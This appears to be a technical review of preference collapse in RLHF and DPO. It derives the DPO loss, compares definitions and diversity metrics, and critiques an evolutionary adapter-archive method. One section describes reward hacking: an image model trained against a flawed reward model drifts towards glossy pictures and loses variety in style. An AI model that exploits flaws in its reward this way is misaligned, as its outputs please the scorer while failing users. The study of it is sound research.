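# Preference collapse in gradient-based preference optimisation, and whether archives of diverse solutions avoid it

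## Preference optimisation and the claim that archives avoid its collapse

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to favour the responses that people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to score responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not.

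Preference optimisation often leaves models with less varied answers and a stronger lean towards majority opinion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Researchers disagree about the cause and therefore about the remedy. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, attribute the collapse to training by gradient descent. They propose evolving a population of models instead, and storing models that differ from one another in an archive.

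### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one that a person liked better. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a drink suggestion, where one response proposes coffee and the other tea. The response that the labeller picks is the winner, $y_w$, and the other is the loser, $y_l$. A widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic has about 170,000 such pairs.

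A preference pair records only which response won, not by how much or what sort of person chose it. Yet labellers often disagree, and Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from earlier work with trained labellers. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines a preference probability as the chance that a person picked at random prefers one response to the other. Under this definition, if coffee beats tea with probability 0.7, then 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea. The probability would also be 0.7 if everyone were identical and each person chose coffee 70% of the time, and pairwise data alone does not distinguish the two cases.

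To turn these wins and losses into something a model can maximise, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and assumes that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Put more simply, the odds that people prefer the first response are the exponential of the difference in reward. A 70:30 split means odds of about 2.33 and so a reward difference of about 0.85. A 90:10 split gives 2.20, and a bare 51:49 majority gives 0.04. The minority that wants tea therefore shows up only in the size of the gap.

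The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change its predictions, and DPO depends on this property.

In RLHF, developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to the labelled pairs. They choose its weights to maximise the probability of the observed labels under the formula above, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

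### Reward minus a penalty

The next step is to train the language model to earn high reward. The literature calls the model a policy here, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy as it stood before preference training, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning, is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

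averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a weight called beta ($\beta$).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often, a policy that suggests coffee 80% of the time has a divergence of about 0.19, and one that always suggests coffee has a divergence of 0.69.

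Without the penalty, the best policy would always return the highest-reward response, even if another response scored almost as high. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for keeping the penalty. The first is that the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that produces very different text can earn high rewards for bad answers. The second is that the penalty maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. Much of the dispute is about how well the penalty does this.

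RLHF usually optimises this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe this procedure as complex and often unstable, and they developed DPO to avoid it.

### The DPO derivation

The objective above has an exact solution, and DPO starts from it:

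$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The reference model's probability for each response is multiplied by the exponential of reward divided by beta, then divided by a constant, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. A small beta lets reward differences dominate, while a large one keeps the policy near the reference model.

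Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues include a short proof in their appendix. With some rearranging, the objective for a given prompt becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

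$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The model needs only the difference between two rewards, both responses answer the same prompt, and so the awkward $\beta \log Z(x)$ term appears twice and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable gives the DPO loss:

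$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

where $i$ stands for the winner, $w$, or the loser, $l$, and the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. There is no reward model to fit, and no need to generate text during training. The quantity $s_i$ serves as an implicit reward: a response counts as good to the extent that the policy has made it likelier than it was. The KL penalty has no term of its own any more. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts the point, the constraint is now implicit in the use of the reference model.

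Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. Each gradient step then raises the log-probability of winners and lowers that of losers, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

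Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum if some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a further assumption that the derivation leaves implicit. When this assumption fails, a slightly altered policy achieves a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum, so the two methods have different optima. Even when they share an optimum, a training run with a finite dataset and a limited number of steps may not reach it.

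Three variants recur in the debate, all trained by gradient descent. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. (The loss also pulls back gaps beyond the target, which a hinge would ignore, so Guo and colleagues' description of it as a squared hinge loss is inaccurate.) Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response instead of pairs, and values each response on an S-shaped curve modelled on how people perceive gains and losses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, introduced odds ratio preference optimisation, which drops the reference model, and the KL penalty with it, and adds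 to the ordinary fine-tuning loss a term that favours higher odds for the winner than for the loser.

### Adapters and the evolutionary alternative

A language model has billions of weights, so keeping many separately trained copies takes a lot of storage. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction $\Delta W = BA$ to a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. The developer chooses which weight matrices to correct, and the pairs of small matrices for all of them make up an adapter.

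The saving comes from the rank, the inner dimension that $B$ and $A$ share. A matrix's adapter has rank × (inputs + outputs) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a width of 4,096 and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million numbers, while its adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a threefold cut in GPU memory.

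This makes it practical to keep a population of models, since they can share one frozen base and differ only in their adapters. Thirty-two adapters of the size just described would together contain an eighth as many numbers as the full matrix.

An evolutionary algorithm can then search among adapters without computing any gradient. It starts with many adapters, gives each small random weights, has each resulting model answer the same prompts, and scores the answers. It then copies the adapters that score well, adds random noise to the copies, sometimes blends two, scores the new adapters, and repeats. Selecting on score alone can fill the population with near-copies of one successful adapter, so some algorithms also favour candidates that differ from the rest, and some keep an archive, which stores different kinds of solution in separate cells. The search produces a set of models, and variety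 across that set is different from variety in the answers one model gives to one prompt.

### The disputed claim

Guo and colleagues, writing in May 2026, argue that a gradient run starts at one point in weight space, follows the slope of one loss, and settles in one basin. They suppose that the space contains many basins, each satisfying a different subset of preferences, and call these preference modes. An idealised gradient run then reaches exactly one mode, so finding $k$ modes would take a number of runs proportional to $k$, each trained to convergence. They argue that IPO, KTO and ORPO refine the loss but don't remove this limitation, since all three still end in "single local minima determined by initialization".

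A population, by contrast, searches from many points at once, and an adapter in the archive can be replaced only by a better one in the same cell. Guo and colleagues conclude that coverage of the modes cannot shrink during the search. In their experiments, with equal computing budgets, the evolved adapters covered more preferences than ORPO and had about half its collapse rate.

They define gradient-based methods in a footnote as those that optimise a single loss by backpropagation. For them, the important distinction is between pursuing one objective, whether by gradients or evolution, and searching for several with a population that preserves diversity. They present the theory as motivation, without a formal guarantee, and concede that practical optimisers with momentum may not behave like the idealised one. They also acknowledge that they used automatic scorers instead of human judges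 and that their results come from a 7-billion-parameter model.

The claim is that following a single trajectory causes collapse and that a population with an archive escapes it. Either part could be true without the other. One rival explanation is that the objective causes collapse. According to Xiao and colleagues, its KL term biases the policy even when the reward model is perfect. Another is that the data causes it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the KL penalty has no effect when labels are one-sided. A third is that collapse comes from the way DPO's updates move probability from one response to another.

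## What preference collapse means

Researchers use "collapse" for at least four different outcomes, and a training method can avoid one while producing another.

### Four meanings

Xiao and colleagues define preference collapse by comparing a trained policy with people on pairs of responses to a prompt. The policy has collapsed if, when it can give only those two responses, its probabilities for them are extreme, such as 100% and 0%, although people are divided. A milder distortion is bias but not collapse, as in their example of a model that prefers apples to oranges 90:10 when people split 70:30. Applying the definition requires an estimate of what people prefer, which the reward model supplies in their own experiments.

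One difficulty is that the definition concerns two particular texts. A language model multiplies one factor per token (a word or part of a word) to get a response's probability, so long responses are usually far less probable than short ones. Xiao and colleagues found that their reference models' odds between two sampled responses were very often close to 0 or 1, and suggest that differences in length may partly explain this. Extreme odds between two texts therefore need not mean extreme odds between two opinions, since the same opinion can appear in many other texts.

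Mode collapse is a looser term for a loss of variety in one model's output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it to describe how a model's samples become less diverse after reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a policy that concentrates on a small region of high-reward outputs, which it says quality scores for individual outputs cannot reveal because each output is good on its own. Neither description mentions minorities, and a model can lose variety in phrasing or format even on a prompt about which nobody disagrees.

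*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines collapse relative to a target. A model's outputs have collapsed if they are, on average, more similar to one another than the target's are. This definition also allows for the opposite fault, over-dispersion, and the paper reports that some models are too diverse for some datasets.

A policy can produce more varied output than another and still match preferences less well. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with beta at 1, standard RLHF gave a policy with an entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability) of 1.05 and a divergence of 2.23 from the reward model's preferences. Their alternative method, at its best setting, reduced the divergence to 1.57, but entropy also fell, to 0.79.

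Guo and colleagues define a set of models as collapsed when its members together represent fewer than $0.7k$ of the $k$ preference modes despite a low training loss. They take $k$ to be about 50, so the threshold is about 35. They attribute the 70% figure to their analysis of the final archives, but that analysis only describes what the archives contain and does not derive a threshold. For the term, they cite a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues on generalisation and output diversity, a topic closer to mode collapse.

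Under this definition, a model that reaches only one mode has collapsed whenever there are two or more, because the threshold for two modes is already 1.4. The paper's idealised argument assumes that a gradient run reaches exactly one mode. The experiments measure coverage as the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. But a single model trained with ORPO covers 70.0% of the clusters and one trained with DPO covers 67.1%, or about 35 and 34 clusters. The modes in the theory therefore cannot be the same thing as the clusters in the experiments.

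### Preference mode collapse in image models

The similar term "preference mode collapse" comes from work on text-to-image models. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. The reward model in the paper's main experiments, HPS-v2.1, overrates smooth, glossy pictures. Training with it pushes the image model towards that look whatever the prompt, and human evaluators would rate the results lower than HPS-v2.1 does.

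To measure the effect, they wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four aspects of a picture: the identity of the people in it, artistic style, layout and tone. Each prompt specifies the attribute the picture should have. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model still produces different pictures when asked for different things. Most work on mode collapse in language models instead examines repeated answers to one prompt.

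Training the image model FLUX with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367. But its coverage of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and its score for variation in photographic tone fell from 0.408 to 0.168. When training also used a second reward model, CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits its prompt, style coverage fell only to 0.133 and the tone score only to 0.316.

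They correct the reward in order to prevent this loss. They first freeze the image model and learn a direction in the reward model's representation of prompts that offsets the reward model's bias, then train the image model against the adjusted score. The trained model scored 0.253 on style coverage and 0.412 on tone, both above the original FLUX, with an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343. The benchmark is their own, but they also report that their method had the best win rate in a user study. They trained only with gradients, so in this case a better reward was enough to prevent the loss without a population or archive.

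The collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe can occur even with a perfect reward model, but only if people disagree. Preference mode collapse, by contrast, requires a faulty reward, and it can occur even if everyone would prefer the pictures that the model no longer makes.

### Two things that are not preference collapse

Model collapse is a separate problem from preference collapse. In model collapse, models degrade because developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones, and rare material gradually disappears. This can happen without any preference training.

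Convergence on a correct answer is not a fault. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It defines an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Convergence leaves people out only when a question has several reasonable answers.

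Even when an assistant is uncertain about a fact, it does not need to vary its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time.

### Within-policy and between-policy diversity

Within-policy diversity is variety among the responses that one model gives to one prompt. Between-policy diversity is variety across the members of a set of models. Suppose that each user is assigned at random to one of $M$ models. The distribution of answers across all users is then the average of the models' distributions, $\bar\pi$, and its entropy $H$ splits exactly into two parts:

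$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(\pi_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_m \,\|\, \bar\pi).$$

The first term is the average variety within each model, and the second is how far the models differ from their common average. If ten models each always give one answer, and no two give the same one, the first term is zero and the second is $\log 10$, about 2.30. If ten identical models each give all ten answers equally often, the first term is $\log 10$ and the second is zero, so the total is the same. Users as a whole see the same mix of answers in both cases, but a person who asks one model the same question repeatedly gets one answer in the first case and all ten in the second.

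A large set of models does not guarantee between-policy diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and compared the responses by embedding similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models produced identical sentences. They warn that an ensemble may add little real diversity if its members share training and alignment. Adapters evolved on one frozen base share far more, because they all use the same base weights.

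These figures probably overstate the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison was with responses to unrelated prompts, which are much less similar. Answers to the same request will be somewhat alike because they are about the same thing, and the paper attributes much of the reported homogeneity to this. Some effect remained under its stricter baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity, so the models could still produce some of the missing variety without retraining. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

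### Four test cases

The table applies the four meanings to four simple cases. Each drink, opinion or view counts as one preference mode, and training loss is assumed to be low.

| Case | Extreme odds despite divided preferences | Mode collapse | Fewer than 70% of modes covered | Preference mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People split 51:49 between two drinks, and the model always suggests the majority's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the reward model overrates that drink |
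| People are divided, and one model gives a single opinion in varied wording | Yes | No for wording, yes for opinion | Yes | Only if a flaw in the reward causes it |
| Ten deterministic models cover ten views between them | Yes, for each model | Yes, for each model | No | Only if a flaw in the reward causes it |
| A factual question has one right answer, which the model always gives | No | Yes if any low variety counts, no relative to a suitable target | No | No |

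The 51:49 split is Xiao and colleagues' example of collapse under an accurate reward model with no penalty. This is not reward hacking, because coffee really is the more popular drink. A model that always suggests coffee by default may still suggest tea when a user asks for something else, so it could do well on a benchmark like Chen and colleagues'.

If a model expresses one opinion in many wordings, its responses would look varied under a measure based on shared words. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) separates opinion from wording by using a language model to label the stance of each response as yes, no, both or other. A model could also have the opposite problem, expressing every opinion but always in the same format.

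The ten deterministic models are a difficult case for the claim that archives avoid collapse, because the result depends on the definition. They succeed completely under Guo and colleagues' definition, but each one has collapsed under the other two definitions that compare outputs. If the system assigns users to models at random, the combined answers match public opinion only if the ten views are equally common. EvoPref's archives hold 187 adapters on average, while each gradient baseline produces one model, so a definition that measures diversity across a set of models favours the archive from the start.

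The factual question shows problems with two measures. EvoPref's collapse rate is the share of prompts whose responses are over 90% similar in template, so it counts any factual prompt that a model always answers in the same form as collapsed. The definition by extreme odds classifies the factual question correctly only when labellers agree. If 10% of them choose the wrong answer by mistake, the Bradley-Terry model treats the 90:10 split as it would a difference in taste, and a policy that ignores the mistaken 10% would meet the definition of preference collapse.

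### Three goals of pluralism

Whether a narrow model is a problem depends on what the developer wants it to do for people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three such goals, which they call forms of pluralism.

- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It suits simulated surveys and other uses where the model stands in for a population. Someone must choose the population, and common opinions appear often even if they are harmful.
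- **Overton pluralism** means that the model presents every reasonable answer, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Someone must decide what is reasonable, and a poor decision can give weak positions false balance.
- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully reflects a perspective or value when asked to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation here, since it steers a model to the values of one user. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

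Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may not be able to meet all three goals, and that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. Suppose, in the drinks example, that 70% of people want coffee and 30% want tea. A distributional model suggests coffee in 70% of its responses and tea in the rest. An Overton model mentions both drinks every time, possibly in the same words, so it can have almost no within-policy diversity and still leave nobody out. A steerable model suggests tea to every tea drinker and coffee to everyone else.

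Matching the population's proportions can serve individuals worse than collapse does. Suppose 70% of people want coffee, 30% want tea, and the model knows nothing about the user. Always suggesting coffee disappoints 30% of people. Suggesting coffee 70% of the time and tea the rest disappoints 42%, because people who want coffee get tea 30% of the time and people who want tea get coffee 70% of the time. More variety helps an individual only if the model can tell which answer that person wants, or offers both.

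Developers therefore use different methods for different goals. To match a population, Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a model on more of that population's writing or on its survey answers. To cover every reasonable view, *Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses several models, each trained for a particular community, to comment on a question, and another model to merge their comments into one response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover those views. For steerable pluralism, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists personalised reward models and methods that adapt a model to a group from a few examples.

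Experimental evidence also suggests that a narrow default and a loss of steerability need separate repairs. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer reflects one end of a cultural scale, such as collectivism or individualism. They trained each model towards one end only, so the results do not describe deployed models, whose training mixes many aims. They then measured which answer each model chose by default and whether it could follow the opposite view when told to.

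Both effects appeared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and worsened as training went on. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow the opposite view declined more gradually. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, and in only a small share could it tell but did not comply.

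Further training on recognition alone, using questions about which answer expresses which view, restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues used stance-distribution matching. The developer prescribes how often each view should appear, a language model labels the views in the responses, and training maximises reward while keeping the mix of views close to the prescribed one. In their experiments, this raised reward on one cultural scale and moved the default answers on another scale closer to the target.

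An archive of adapters could serve any of these goals, but each would require something extra. To match a population, the operator would have to choose adapters at random in the right proportions. To offer every reasonable view, another model would have to merge the adapters' answers. To follow an individual, the system would need a way to identify which adapter suits that person. Guo and colleagues propose choosing an adapter by context at deployment. But their archive sorts adapters by scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so two adapters with opposite opinions and the same scores would compete for a single cell.

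## How collapse is measured and how much is found

Most studies of diversity sample several responses to each prompt, often 16, and calculate how much the responses differ. The results depend on what counts as a difference. Some measures compare wording, others compare meaning, and a few compare a model's probabilities with people's preferences. Measures for sets of models often use scores instead of text.

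### Wording

Guo and colleagues give the 90% threshold for EvoPref's collapse rate but no formula for template similarity, so other researchers cannot reproduce the figure exactly. The threshold also hides differences of degree, since responses that are 89% similar count as not collapsed. Because the rate measures form, a model that gives one opinion in many forms scores well.

Self-BLEU measures shared phrases. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in a text also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats the other responses to the same prompt as the references and averages over the $K$ responses:

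$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big).$$

The score for phrase overlap between responses runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means more varied wording. Synonyms lower it even when the content stays the same. It tends to rise with the number of responses, because each new response gives the others more phrases to match.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts how many different word sequences appear. If the responses contain $T$ sequences of length $n$, of which $U$ are different, and the vocabulary has $V$ entries, then

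$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

The denominator of EAD is the number of different sequences that random draws from the vocabulary would produce, which corrects for longer responses containing more sequences. Like Self-BLEU, EAD cannot distinguish a new idea from a rewording of an old one.

### Meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings $e_i$ of each pair of responses:

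$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A value of 0 means that all the responses have the same embedding. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses this version. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides by $K^2$ and includes each response's zero distance from itself, which lowers the result by a sixteenth when there are 16 responses. The two papers also use different embedding models, so their values aren't directly comparable.

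Embedding distance is a poor measure of differences in opinion. A response in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against it share a topic and many words, so their embeddings may be close together. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can detect that a model's output has narrowed but can't identify which perspectives have disappeared.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the cosine similarity matrix divided by $K$. The score is 1 if the responses are identical and $K$ if their embeddings are all at right angles. Because it uses the same similarities, it does not independently confirm a result from embedding distance.

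Some studies test for disagreement more directly with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text entails or contradicts another. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over all pairs of responses and subtract the result from 1. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. This comes closer to measuring opinion, but a model that contradicts itself may be incoherent rather than pluralistic. Their classifier works on single sentences, so they compare responses sentence by sentence, in order. Two responses that make the same points in a different order can therefore look less alike than they are.

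Researchers can also use another language model to rate diversity. Slocum and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate small groups of responses from 1 to 5 on how much their content differed. The ratings fell at the highest sampling temperatures, where the text starts to break down. GPT-4o-mini often rated poor text as less diverse, so its ratings reflect quality as well as diversity.

NoveltyBench, one of the benchmarks in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), reports a count of distinct answers. Such a count assigns each response $y_i$ to a group $c(y_i)$ of responses that give the same answer, and then counts the groups:

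$$N_{\text{distinct}} = \big|\{c(y_1), \ldots, c(y_K)\}\big|.$$

The count of distinct answers doesn't reflect how often each one appears. Nine suggestions of coffee and one of tea give a count of 2, and so do five of each. The count also depends on how finely answers are grouped, since two responses that recommend coffee for different reasons could count as one answer or two.

### Probabilities

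Entropy uses the model's own probabilities:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Researchers estimate entropy by sampling responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities, because nobody can sum over every possible response. Gibberish raises entropy, and so can writing longer responses, which usually have lower probabilities. A larger problem is that entropy treats every different text as a different outcome. A model that expresses one view in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9 nats, while a model that expresses five views equally often, each in a single wording, has an entropy of only 1.6 nats.

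Preference-matching divergence, which Xiao and colleagues use, compares the policy with people. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and that the policy gives it probability $q$ when it must choose between the two. A divergence for that pair is

$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If people split 70:30, a policy that also splits 70:30 has a divergence of 0. A 90:10 policy has a divergence of 0.15, and a 99.9:0.1 policy has 1.46. A 50:50 policy has the highest possible entropy but a divergence of 0.08, so maximising variety does not minimise the divergence. The measure's weakness is that someone has to supply $p$. If a reward model supplies it, the reward model's errors affect the result.

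### Scores for sets of models

EvoPref defines preference coverage as the share of 50 prompt clusters in which a model's accuracy is above 60%. This measures how widely the model succeeds, not how much its answers vary. If accuracy means agreement with the labelled preference, a model that always picks the answer the majority prefers scores 70% in a cluster where people split 70:30, so that cluster counts as covered. The model could cover all 50 clusters without ever picking the answer a minority prefers.

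Grid coverage is the share of an archive's cells that are occupied. EvoPref fills an average of 187 of 1,000 cells, or 18.7%. That isn't necessarily low, since many cells represent combinations of scores that are poor or unattainable. The cell boundaries are also arbitrary. Each cell is 0.1 wide, so two adapters that score 0.799 and 0.801 for helpfulness fall in different cells, while two that score 0.71 and 0.79 can share one.

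Hypervolume combines the scores of a whole set. With $m$ objectives and a reference point at zero, each solution $s$ with scores $f_1(s), \ldots, f_m(s)$ defines a box, and the hypervolume is the volume that the boxes cover together:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S) = \mathrm{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{s \in S} [0, f_1(s)] \times \cdots \times [0, f_m(s)]\Big).$$

Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores, measured from a reference point, that at least one solution in a set beats on every objective. Measured from (0, 0), two models with scores of (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) have a hypervolume of 0.63 + 0.63 − 0.49, or 0.77. A single model with scores of (0.88, 0.88) has a higher hypervolume, 0.774. Hypervolume therefore reflects quality at least as much as spread, and a good value doesn't show that a set is diverse. Although it can be calculated for a single model, Guo and colleagues don't report it for DPO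 or ORPO.

### One question, two sets of ten responses

Slocum and colleagues give the example of asking how best to reduce income inequality. Their possible answers are to raise the minimum wage, expand education and job training, introduce a universal basic income, or lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs. A fifth would be to strengthen trade unions.

Suppose one model gives ten responses that all recommend a higher minimum wage, each worded differently. A second model recommends each of the five policies twice, always in the same 50-word template with only four words changed. For the embedding distances, assume two wordings of the same view have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two templated responses with different policies might have a similarity of 0.9 under one embedding model and 0.7 under another. For the divergence, assume people split evenly between the five policies.

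| Measure | Ten wordings, one view | One template, five views | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% similar in template | No | Yes | One view |
| Self-BLEU | Low | 1 | One view |
| Entropy over exact texts | 2.30 | 1.61 | One view |
| Embedding distance | 0.20 | 0.09 or 0.27 | Depends on the embedding model |
| Entropy over views | 0 | 1.61 | Five views |
| Distinct answers | 1 | 5 | Five views |
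| Divergence from people's views | Infinite | 0 | Five views |
| Grid cell and hypervolume | Same if scores are equal | Same if scores are equal | Neither |

Self-BLEU reaches its maximum for the templated set because every response in it has an exact duplicate. On this measure, the model that offers all five policies looks fully collapsed, while the model that offers only one looks diverse. EvoPref's collapse rate gives the same ranking. A method could therefore improve on both measures without adding any opinions.

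The same conflict appears in real models. Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model (one that has had only pretraining) with a later version trained to reason before answering. On a story-writing task, the later version used more varied words, raising EAD from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more alike, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

### The set-size effect

A set of models has more chances to cover a cluster than one model has. Suppose that each of $M$ models independently passes a cluster with probability $p$, and that the cluster counts as covered if at least one model passes. The probability of coverage is then

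$$1 - (1-p)^M.$$

If each model independently covers a cluster with probability $p = 0.67$, about the coverage that Guo and colleagues report for DPO, then at least one of two models covers it with probability 0.891, and at least one of three with probability 0.964. The three models could be DPO runs that differ only in their random seeds. Because coverage increases without a better algorithm, a set's union coverage is not comparable with one model's coverage.

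Independence is a favourable assumption, because if all the models pass the same 67% of clusters, their union stays at 67% however many models there are. Adapters that share a base model probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. The gap between the union and the average member is informative about between-policy diversity only when compared with the gap for another set of equal size.

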